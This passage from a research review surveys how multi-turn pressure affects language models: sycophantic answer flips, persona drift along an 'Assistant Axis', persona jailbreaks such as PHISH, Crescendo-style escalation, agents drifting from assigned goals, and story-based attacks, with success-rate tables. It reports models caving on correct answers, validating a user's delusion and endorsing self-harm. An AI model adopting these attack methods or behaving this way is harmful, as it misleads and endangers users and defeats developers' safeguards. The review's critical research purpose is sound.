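The paper claims that random confidence scores worked better than real ones. GPT-5.1 averaged 98.88% with random scores, 98.29% with scores from its answer tokens and 98.50% with no scores. The gap between random and real scores is 0.59 percentage points, or about 27 answers out of 4,600, on one model, and the paper reports no significance test for it. Another table gives GPT-5.1 98.92% without CARG, which is higher than its result with random scores. The data therefore support the conclusion that CARG didn't help here, but not that random scores did. GPT-5.1 also had very little room to improve, so Claude 4.5 or DeepSeek-R1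 would have made a more informative test.

### Predicting the first wrong answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, apply survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last, to the same kind of conversation. The "death" is the first wrong answer. The hazard $h(t)$ is the probability that the model fails in round $t$ if it has survived until then, and the probability of surviving through round $t$ is

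$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\bigl(1 - h(u)\bigr).$$

A constant hazard of 5% per round, for example, leaves 66% of conversations intact after eight rounds.

Across 36,951 turns from nine models, the hazard rose sharply when a user message differed greatly in meaning from the one before it. For GPT-4o, the increase was about 4.7 times in one of the fitted statistical models. But there were only eight scripted messages, so the difference in meaning between two consecutive messages partly identifies the second one. The increase may therefore reflect the type of pressure rather than the change in meaning.

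The paper also reports that cumulative drift, the sum of all these distances so far, protects the model. This is doubtful because cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues, so longer conversations collect more of it whether or not it helps. As stated, the claim also contradicts the paper's description of its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift. Those conversations failed after a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with 7.8 or more for the low-risk group.

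A monitor built from one of the fitted models did better than a simple threshold on drift. In 140 test conversations, it warned before the first wrong answer in 76% of those that failed, with a median lead of two turns, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the rest. But 88 of the 140 conversations failed, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If 5% of 1,000 conversations failed, the same rates would produce 38 correct warnings and about 180 false ones. The test was also retrospective, so nobody knows whether a warning would have helped prevent the mistake.

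### False premises and long arguments

A user can also pressure a model without disagreeing with it, by taking something false for granted. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called HAUNT. A model first writes two true and two false statements about each of 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. It then judges whether each statement is true, without seeing its original labels. Finally, a user tells the model that the two false events are their favourite scenes.

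In the film test, DeepSeek accepted 64.6% of the false scenes and Gemini 58.7%, often praising the user's choice, while GPT-5 accepted 13.3%, Grok 4 11.2%, and Claude Opus 4 very few. All five had recognised more than 90% of their own true and false statements in the second step, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. In a separate test, the user asked about a scene that refers to Hitler. About 12% of the films contain such a scene, but GPT-5 confirmed it for 46% of films after one question and for 68% after a second.

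Claude's performance here is almost the reverse of its result on MT-Consistency. The versions differ, but so do the tasks, since correcting a stranger's memory of a film differs from defending one's own answer against a crowd. A ranking of models under one kind of pressure may therefore be a poor predictor of their ranking under another.

Models change their opinions more easily than their factual answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them argue with another model for ten rounds, and asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated views after a debate and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with information. Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% and 27.2% in the same two conditions.

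Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions just from reading long texts. Models that did their own web research changed fewer, between 1.7 and 10.8%. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a view, such as support for veganism when picking a vegan restaurant. The models' stated views shifted early in a conversation, while their tool choices kept shifting as it went on. A changed view can therefore affect what an agent does, and it may carry over into later tasks.

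The large figures come from contested cases, since the researchers chose safety requests that one model accepted and another refused. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed correct answer, so a model that changes its position after ten rounds may be responding to a good argument.

### When changing an answer is right

The main objection to counting flips is that a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on MT-Consistency but be useless to anyone who had spotted a real mistake. *Firm or Fickle?* acknowledges that a good model should correct its wrong answers, but tests only answers that were right to begin with. Dutta and colleagues admit that, without an independent answer key, HAUNT can't distinguish a model that gives in to pressure from one that corrects a mistake it made in the first step.

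Bayes' rule offers a standard for how far an objection should move a model:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, and users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. An objection lowers the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 3:1, so the model should now be 75% sure and keep its answer. Five repetitions by the same user add almost nothing, because they aren't independent. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses this standard to define factual sycophancy as updating by more than the evidence justifies. It also points out that these quantities are usually unknown in a real conversation.

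Researchers can separate the two cases by controlling what the user supplies. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) responded to right answers by proposing a wrong one without evidence, and to wrong answers with a note containing evidence for the right one. The rates below are averages over four question sets.

| Model | Right answers dropped under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected when the user states the same evidence |
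|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned right answers when given no reason to more often than they corrected wrong ones when given a good reason. All four models gave the same evidence less weight when it came from the user. Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at using evidence. On one set of questions, Llama-3.1 gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often but corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often. However, the evidence in the test always supports the right answer, so a model that accepted every note it read would get full marks.

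An objection without evidence can still be useful if it prompts the model to check its work. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small open models gave up right answers and corrected wrong ones after the same uninformative objection. The result depended on how much the models could write before answering again. With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. So a test that demands an immediate answer can make such objections look more harmful than they are.

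If a model's initial accuracy is $a$, it corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and it drops a share $k$ of its right ones, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k,$$

so pushback helps when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Accurate models have more to lose and less to gain. Applied to the averages on MT-Consistency, the formula gives very different verdicts on the two extremes. Claude 4.5 lost about 13 points of accuracy from abandoned answers and had only 5 points' worth of wrong answers to correct, so the pressure would have hurt it even if it had corrected every one. GPT-5.1 would have come out ahead by correcting little more than 5% of its mistakes.

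Lee tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the challenge never named a wrong answer, so larger models and more specific pressure may give other results. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) mentions two earlier studies that also examine both helpful and harmful changes of answer. SycEval separates false reversals from helpful corrections, and Belief-R found that models that update on real evidence also risk dropping sound conclusions.

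A revision is warranted, rather than a capitulation, if the model can point to new evidence or to an error in its earlier working. Telling the model to require such a reason is not enough. When Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without one, the share of right answers it dropped fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. *Thinking-in-Bets* has the agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. The agent can then compare the objection with this record, and a reviewer can check whether anything except the user's mood has changed.

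## Inputs that displace the assistant's character

Those tests pressure the model to change an answer, and it usually keeps playing the same assistant when it does. Other inputs change which character is answering. Some are attacks, but a user who only wants to talk about a bad week can have the same effect.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

Whether a reply sounds out of character is partly a matter of taste, so a measure from inside the model helps. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built one for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. These are open-weight models, meaning their developers publish the weights, so anyone can read the activations.

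The researchers listed 275 roles, from tutor and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five instructions for playing each one. Under every instruction the model answered the same 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers per role. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each answer was fully in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the answers that passed, which gave a vector $r_i$. They did the same for the model answering as itself, which gave a vector $a$. The Assistant Axis is the difference between $a$ and the average role,

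$$v = a - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

The model's position is the projection of its current activations onto $v$. A high value means the model is close to its default character, and a low value means it is closer to the average role.

Subtracting any two averages gives a direction, so the Assistant Axis needs some independent support. Part of that support comes from principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using information about which character is the default. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters to roles such as consultant and evaluator, with the default Assistant almost at the far end. At the models' middle layers, the direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 (1 would mean the same direction).

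The other evidence is causal and comes from steering, in which Lu and colleagues added a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model was writing. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally replied that it was a language model made by Alibaba, but when it was also steered away from the Assistant, it said it came from São Paulo. Llama and Gemma began writing mystical, poetic prose when steered strongly enough.

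The axis is still a coarse summary. Together, the directions that distinguish the roles account for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, without claiming that it is the single direction that represents the Assistant.

The scale also varies by language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Two English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, while the other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary answers fell below the level that counts as normal in English, and generally further below it in languages with less text on the web. A monitor calibrated in English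 could therefore report drift in an ordinary Swahili conversation.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that in such languages the model starts out closer to role-play, so it would take less to move it fully into a role. That would fit the higher success rate of jailbreaks there. But their own role-play instructions worked less well in those languages: 38% of answers were fully in character, against 82% in the languages with the most text. I suspect part of the effect is that the model writes Swahili less competently, and nobody checked the machine translations of the prompts by hand.

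### Conversations that move a model

Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what shifts a model along the axis. Coding and writing conversations kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about the model's own nature moved them well away. This happened in all three tested models with all three simulated users, although no user attempted a jailbreak.

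The pattern was similar for individual messages. The model stayed in its assistant character when users asked for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. It drifted from that character when users disclosed something painful, told it to stop hedging about its nature, demanded to know what its existence felt like, or asked it to write in a particular voice. A writing assistant can therefore leave its character while doing exactly what the user asked.

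In one case study, a user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but by the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, it was telling them they weren't losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. Both models' positions on the axis fell as the conversations went on. When the researchers replayed the conversations and prevented that fall with activation capping, a defence explained in a later section, the models replied more carefully. This suggests that the change of character partly caused the original replies.

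It may not have been the whole cause, since a model that merely agrees with its user could have produced much of the same text. The examples were also hand-picked, and a researcher or another model played the user, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it happens to real people.

### Does drift accumulate?

One result from Lu and colleagues counts against the idea that "drift" builds up a little with each turn. They converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a message's meaning) and used them to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The latest message alone explained 53 to 77% of the variance in the reply's position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

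These two figures can both be right, although they look hard to reconcile. The latest message largely determines where the model is, but how far the model has just moved also depends on its starting point, which the previous message set.

Suppose that the model has no drift of its own, and that its position is just the effect of the latest message plus noise. Let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in position that the message explains, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects of consecutive messages. The share of the variance in the change that the latest message explains through this effect is then

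$$R^2_{\text{change}} = \frac{R^2\,(1-\rho)^2}{2\,(1-\rho R^2)}.$$

With $R^2 = 0.65$ and $\rho = 0.55$, this comes to 0.10. So a model with no memory would produce both reported figures if each message in a conversation somewhat resembles the one before it, as messages usually do.

This doesn't prove that the models have no memory, because a user's twelfth message responds to eleven earlier replies and carries traces of all of them. In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes the models as drifting steadily away from the assistant's character in therapy and philosophy conversations, and the average curves do slope downwards. The slope may come from users saying more intense things as they go on, from the models themselves, or from each influencing the other.

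One case study favours the first reading. Qwen was playing a broker who deals in insider information and was giving unethical advice. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen returned to the Assistant's normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. Harmless questions should not have reversed the drift if drift only accumulated.

A cleaner test keeps the last message fixed and changes only the history. Ding, Yu and colleagues did this in *ContextEcho* (2026) with 57 real coding sessions donated by developers. They copied a session at several points, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as the model's favourite programming language, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored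 each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Drift is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

In a comparison of 23 models on one long session, the gap was at least 0.30 points for 17 models. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In a September 2026 extension, it was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6. Coding may therefore keep a model's character stable while it is coding, but the model won't necessarily keep the same manner when the subject changes.

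Across all 57 sessions, however, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and it shrank slightly afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect. The effect of history therefore appears early and depends more on the kind of text than on its length. An attacker may not need a long run-up, and counting turns is a poor way for a defender to estimate risk.

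The size of the measured effect depends heavily on which model scores it. Averaged over the 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5's gap was 0.165 points, but judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average was positive or negative, and their pooled estimate was about 1% of the scale. The scoring also assumes that a proper assistant disclaims preferences, so in the paper's leading example, a model gets zero for saying that it likes Python. When asked what it is, the model still scored near the top of the scale, so most of what the benchmark counts as drift is a change of manner that many users would not mind. In the comparison of 23 models, every model was continuing a Claude transcript, so some may just have been imitating Claude.

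### A risk rather than a harm

A persona-based jailbreak tells the model to be somebody who would help with a forbidden request. Lu and colleagues drew 1,100 from an existing collection covering 44 kinds of harm. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of the attempts produced a harmful answer, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked without the persona. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200, so judging errors can't explain a difference this large.

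These rates apply to attackers who can write the system prompt, because that is where the persona was placed. Someone chatting with a company's product normally can't do this, but anyone running an open-weight model can, and so can a developer building on a commercial one. None of the three models was a frontier model even when the paper appeared in January 2026, and none reasoned before answering (Qwen can, but the researchers switched this off).

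The jailbreaks also move the model away from the Assistant and towards a villain at the same time. To separate these two effects, the researchers used all 275 roles, including kindly ones. The model played a role and answered a harmless question in the first turn, then received a harmful request in the second. The researchers combined each role with 10 opening questions and followed each of the 2,750 openings with 440 different harmful requests.

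The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. Position therefore accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation between openings (the correlation squared). The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, so a reading there is reassuring. A reading at the other end is much less informative, because harmfulness depends on which character the model has adopted. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar geometry, in which harmless characters cluster tightly, with the default assistant close to them, and harmful ones are more scattered.

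Refusal seems largely separate from the Assistant persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) compares the Assistant Axis with the direction in activations that governs whether a model refuses, and finds a cosine similarity of −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen, where zero would mean the two directions are unrelated. In principle, a model can therefore stop being the Assistant and still refuse. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that steering jailbroken models back towards the Assistant did not turn most replies into refusals. The models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott where they had earlier suggested vandalism.

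Leaving the Assistant character is a risk factor because developers train safe behavior mainly into that character, and another may lack it. But a novelist who wants dialogue for a murderer needs the model to leave the Assistant briefly. A filter that blocked every departure would wrongly flag novelists and cut off people in distress just when their messages had moved the model furthest from the Assistant.

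### Rewriting an assigned personality

Many products put a second character on top of the Assistant. A company might instruct a model to be a patient, agreeable tutor. This character comes from a paragraph in the context, with no training of its own. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that LLaMA-2-70B moved significantly away from such a personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. The usual explanation is that the model's attention to the opening instructions weakens as more text follows them.

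*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called PHISH that exploits this weakness. The attacker can only add user text to the conversation, and can't change the system prompt, the model's replies or its weights. The text contains the kind of answers someone with the opposite personality would give, and the model goes on to answer in the same way, though the text never tells it to change.

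The test describes personality by the Big Five traits from psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each scored from 1 to 5 by a questionnaire before and after the attack. The researchers' measure, the Successful Trait Influence Rate, is

$$\text{STIR} = \frac{100}{4\,|T|}\sum_{i \in T} \max\bigl(0,\; d_i\,(P_i^{\text{after}} - P_i^{\text{before}})\bigr),$$

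where $T$ is the set of targeted traits, $P_i$ is the score on trait $i$, and $d_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the direction in which the attacker wants to push it. If agreeableness falls from 4.6 to 1.4, the shift is 3.2 out of a possible 4, and STIR is 80%. In spite of the name, it is not an attack success rate. A STIR of 80% means that the traits moved 80% of the full scale on average, not that 80% of the attempts worked. Shifts in the wrong direction count as zero, so random variation can only raise the score, though unrelated filler text never scored above about 7%.

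Sandhan and colleagues tested eight models on three questionnaires and compared PHISH with existing attacks that they had adapted to the task. The results on the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 44 items, were:

| Model | STIR for PHISH | STIR for the best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.6% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.3% | 71.9% |
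| o3-mini | 76.7% | 91.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.8% | 72.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 80.6% |
| ChatHaruhi | 45.0% | 54.3% |

By my count, PHISH comes first in 10 of the 24 combinations of model and questionnaire, sometimes by a fraction of a point, though the paper presents it as the strongest attack on most of the models. The table better supports the claim that almost any competent attack displaces an assigned personality. ChatHaruhi, which resisted the attacks best, is a role-playing model whose developers trained it on fixed characters, so its personality doesn't depend on the prompt alone.

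A more serious worry is that high scores may reflect little change in how the model behaves outside the test. The attack supplies answers to personality questions, and the test then asks different personality questions, so a model could score highly just by continuing the pattern of answers. The researchers argue that this can't be ordinary learning from examples, because describing the opposite personality with adjectives and metaphors had no real effect. That is true for GPT-4o, where such descriptions scored under 1%, but they scored 35 to 39% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

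The tests in realistic settings are more informative. Four models played a tutor, a mental health assistant and a customer service agent, and both people and GPT-5 rated the replies. The shift was at most about 30%, on Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which had both shifted by more than 80% on the Big Five Inventory. A 30% shift is still bad in a mental health assistant, and it would be hard to notice from the quality of the work, since scores on reasoning tests fell by only 1 to 6 points.

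Changing one trait also changed others. When the researchers pushed extraversion, openness moved with it (a correlation of 0.94) and neuroticism moved the opposite way. These traits are much more loosely linked in people. An attacker who targets one trait may therefore change the model's whole character, perhaps because the model is inferring what sort of person would give such answers.

The effect on GPT-4o grew with each turn of added material, whereas drift in the coding sessions set in early and then stayed level. This may be because every turn of PHISH is evidence for the same new character, while a coding session isn't evidence for any particular one. A model would plausibly shift further as consistent evidence builds up, but not merely because time passes. The researchers also tried reminding the model of its personality, warning it about manipulation and paraphrasing the attacker's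 text. Each defence gave some protection, but none held reliably as the amount of hostile material increased.

A user who uses PHISH to make a patient tutor rude mostly harms their own lesson. The attack hurts somebody else only if the attacker can insert text into another person's conversation, for instance through a compromised integration. PHISH also targets tone and temperament, so it is a different threat from a conversation that escalates step by step towards a forbidden request, which the next section covers.

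### Does a coherent self-description help?

Developers might try to make a role harder to override by describing it in more detail. In *Prompt Volatility*, de Souza Melo (2026) compared a detailed role description with a sparse one while trying to talk a GPT-4-class model out of its role. The detailed description averaged 2.0 out of 2, and the sparse one averaged 1.43. This is weak evidence, because the study covers one model and two prompts and tests each kind of attack separately. It also scores replies by looking for keywords that fit the role, which the model is more likely to use when given a detailed prompt.

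A more specific hope is that a model will hold on to a self-description more firmly if it contains no contradictions. A model predicts text, and a consistent description should be easier to predict from. In an informal experiment of 4,200 trials, a researcher took six descriptions of an AI's identity from an earlier study and used a language model to help write a second version of each with deliberate contradictions. The descriptions identified the AI with different things, such as its weights, its character or the current conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each received one identity as a system prompt, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like to switch to each identity on a list that included their own.

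The models generally preferred coherence. Every coherent identity got a higher average rating than its contradictory twin, even though the two never appeared in the same trial. But models given a contradictory identity tended to favor keeping it. They gave it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of a contradictory identity and a list of alternatives, and the second highest in the other 12.

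GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for most of this, since they preferred the identity they had been given in every combination. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions. Grok often found them in the other identities while describing its own as consistent. The other three models had a weaker preference for their own identity, but they too rated a contradictory identity higher when it was theirs. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but worked around them, sometimes by deciding that somebody had planted them as a test and that it could ignore them.

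The experiment has no error bars, and it measures a stated preference rather than resistance, because nobody attacked the identities. Still, it weakens the case for coherence as a safeguard. An identity seems to have persisted because it was in the system prompt, and an attacker who could write there would get the same benefit for an identity they chose.

A model's good description of itself may also have little to do with how it behaves. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined models that fine-tuning had made harmful. In a preliminary analysis, the direction in their activations that tracked harmful behaviour was almost unrelated to the direction that tracked their self-assessment. Such a model could describe itself as a careful assistant and still behave harmfully. A direct test of coherence would therefore measure the model's behaviour rather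 than its self-description. It would compare three versions of the same model, one with a coherent identity, one with a contradictory identity and one with none, by running the same persona-based jailbreaks against each and counting the harmful answers.

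## Conversations that shift goals and rules step by step

A model can stay in its assistant character throughout a conversation and still end up doing what its instructions forbid. The museum's ticket assistant from the earlier example has to leave refunds to the staff. A visitor asks it how refunds work, then what the staff look for in a request, then for a draft approval note so that she can see the format. Finally, she asks the assistant to send the note. If she had started with that request, the assistant would probably have refused. By the fourth message, it has already written an approval, so sending it is a small step.

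### Small steps from the model's own words

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced the best-known attack of this kind, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). The attack opens with a harmless question related to the real target. Each later request builds on what the model has just written, so the user hardly has to mention the target. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a larger one. A filter that reads only the user's messages finds little wrong with them, which is one reason some classifiers read the whole conversation.

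The attack exploits the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier replies. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) adds that models give more weight to recent text, particularly text generated during the conversation, and concludes that a model that keeps little history is harder to attack this way. The attacker also benefits if the model judges each request against the previous turn, because small steps can then add up to a large departure without any request being compared with the original instruction. The fading influence of the opening instructions may also help, though the goal-drift experiments described below give this idea less support.

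*PsychoPass* (2026) describes an automated version of the attack, in which one model writes the messages and another scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully it meets the forbidden objective. The attack succeeds if a score passes 0.8 within eight turns. After a refusal, the attacker can go back and try another route, up to twice, so what counts as one attack may include several attempts.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) allowed ten turns and ten such retreats against a Llama model with a circuit breaker, a defence that acts on the model's internal representations. The scoring model counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful, only slightly fewer than against the unprotected model. This figure is rough because the scoring model did not always apply the researchers' definition of success.

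Newer models resist multi-turn attacks better, but unevenly. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) gave two automated attacks, X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, five turns to obtain each of 159 forbidden answers, and five more whenever they failed. The table gives the share of the 159 requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, 10 turns |
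|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

The last four models date from 2026, and attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash about three times as often as against two of the others. These rates are closer to a lower bound than an upper bound, because the attacking model, Qwen2.5-32B, is small and old by 2026 standards. A refined version of X-Teaming also raised the ten-turn rate on GPT-5.6 Luna from 22.0% to 33.9%.

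### Agents that drift from their objective

Gradual pressure can also change an agent's goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the environment pushed it towards another, such as profit. The pressure came from news about successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders, distracting questions, and articles that praised the fund once the agent had strayed. None of this material directly told the agent to change its goal.

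Every stock fitted either one goal or the other, so the researchers could measure drift from the agent's trades instead of relying on its own account. If $\varphi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks fitting its assigned goal, the score for drift through actions is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \varphi_{\text{baseline}} - \varphi_{\text{test}}\bigr).$$

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. A second score, for drift through inaction, is the increase over the baseline in the share of the final portfolio made up of stocks that the agent should have sold. Both scores are averages over 20 runs. Like STIR, they count movement in the other direction as zero, which biases them upwards.

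When the system prompt only named the goal, 30 quarters of pressure produced action scores of 0.25 to 0.37 for agents assigned low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from profit. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's only one and that it should ignore the other. Some of the drift may therefore have been a reasonable response to a vague instruction, since a fund manager has some reason to listen when stakeholders write in about emissions. Messages that appealed to the agent's helpfulness or honesty worked better than blunt demands.

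The agents found it harder to switch goals than to keep the same one. In the goal-switching condition, the agent first pursued profit for 2 to 64 quarters, as a means to its real goal of reducing emissions, and then had to switch back to that goal. The longer it had pursued profit, the more it drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters even without hostile messages, and such messages made the drift worse. Although instructed to sell the old stocks, agents were more likely to keep them than to buy new ones of the wrong kind.

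Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 goal-switching runs. But after the longest detour, with hostile messages, its inaction score was 0.72, meaning stocks it should have sold still made up most of its portfolio. Yet according to the abstract, its adherence was nearly perfect for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length. Most drift scores fell substantially and rose little with length. When they kept the portfolio but emptied the context, drift stopped increasing with the length of the detour. This suggests that the agent was continuing a pattern in its own past behaviour, much as a model in a Crescendo conversation continues from its earlier replies. GPT-4o mini also drifted less when it took over a history that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, though such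 differences were usually not statistically significant.

In another test, the researchers replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of replacements. They treat this as suggestive evidence of pattern-matching. It is weaker evidence about competing goals, because an agent that copies nonsense and stops trading gets a high drift score without pursuing a competing goal. They advise against using the test to compare later frontier models, since it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most conditions.

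### When a story carries the pressure

A story can supply a reason to break a rule, because breaking it may fit the character. The highest reported success rate comes from Ioste, Peres and Finger (2026), in *Statistical Invariance vs. AI Safety*. Their Semantic Hijacking Method starts with a neutral topic and builds on the model's answers, leading up to a request for a narrative on a discriminatory theme. They tested it on nine public chat platforms, using six themes in English and Brazilian Portuguese, for a total of 108 conversations. All nine had refused direct requests on the same themes.

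In the first round, 101 of the 108 conversations ended in seriously harmful text. All 108 did after the researchers reworded the final request, and again when they sent the whole sequence as a single message. The total is 317 of 324 runs, or 97.8%.

A prompted language model and human annotators graded the outputs on a five-level scale, with the top two levels counted as success. The annotators did not know which platform had produced each text. Agreement between the model and the annotators was very high in the first round, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.947 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance). The paper doesn't give the number of annotators, though, and even a questionable scale can produce close agreement. Many of the outputs seem to have imitated speeches and memos from the mid-twentieth century, but the scale doesn't distinguish words a model writes for a historical character from words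 it presents as its own view. The prompts, outputs and platform names are unpublished, which limits misuse but prevents anyone else from checking the grades.

The study was meant to show that accumulated context erodes a model's safeguards. In symbols, the hypothesis is

$$P(\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{request, history}) > P(\text{harmful reply} \mid \text{request alone}).$$

Testing for gradual erosion would require sending the same final request in a new conversation, but Ioste and colleagues compared it with blunter requests. Their results suggest that the effect comes from the wording instead. A new final request removed the last seven failures, and compressing the conversation into one message made no difference. The researchers accept that the method depends on framing rather than conversational memory, which leaves little evidence for gradual erosion.

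*Eliciting and Analyzing Emergent Misalignment in State-of-the-Art Large Language Models* (Panpatil, Dingeto and Park, 2025) describes stories that set a model's values against each other. In one, an AI archivist must either lie or let a disaster destroy humanity's digital records. In another, an emergency coordinator has to maximise an efficiency score that favours treating three moderate injuries over saving a life. The researchers developed ten such stories by hand on Claude Opus 4, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro replay them against five models. Gemini succeeded in 38 of 50 runs (76%), from 4 of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4 to 9 of 10 with each of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's chat model.

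The test ran each story only once per model, and the attacking model judged its own success. Two of the ten stories failed on Claude Opus 4, although all ten had worked on it before, so a single run is an unreliable basis for ranking models. One of the two was the archivist story, which succeeded against all five models according to the text but only three according to the results table. It is also debatable whether the archivist's lie counts as deception by the model, since the only person deceived is fictional.

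A game gives a clearer test because its rules are explicit. In Call of Cthulhu, a horror role-playing game, a referee decides which actions are risky enough to need a dice roll. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, had 22 models act as referee and phrased each player's action in four ways:

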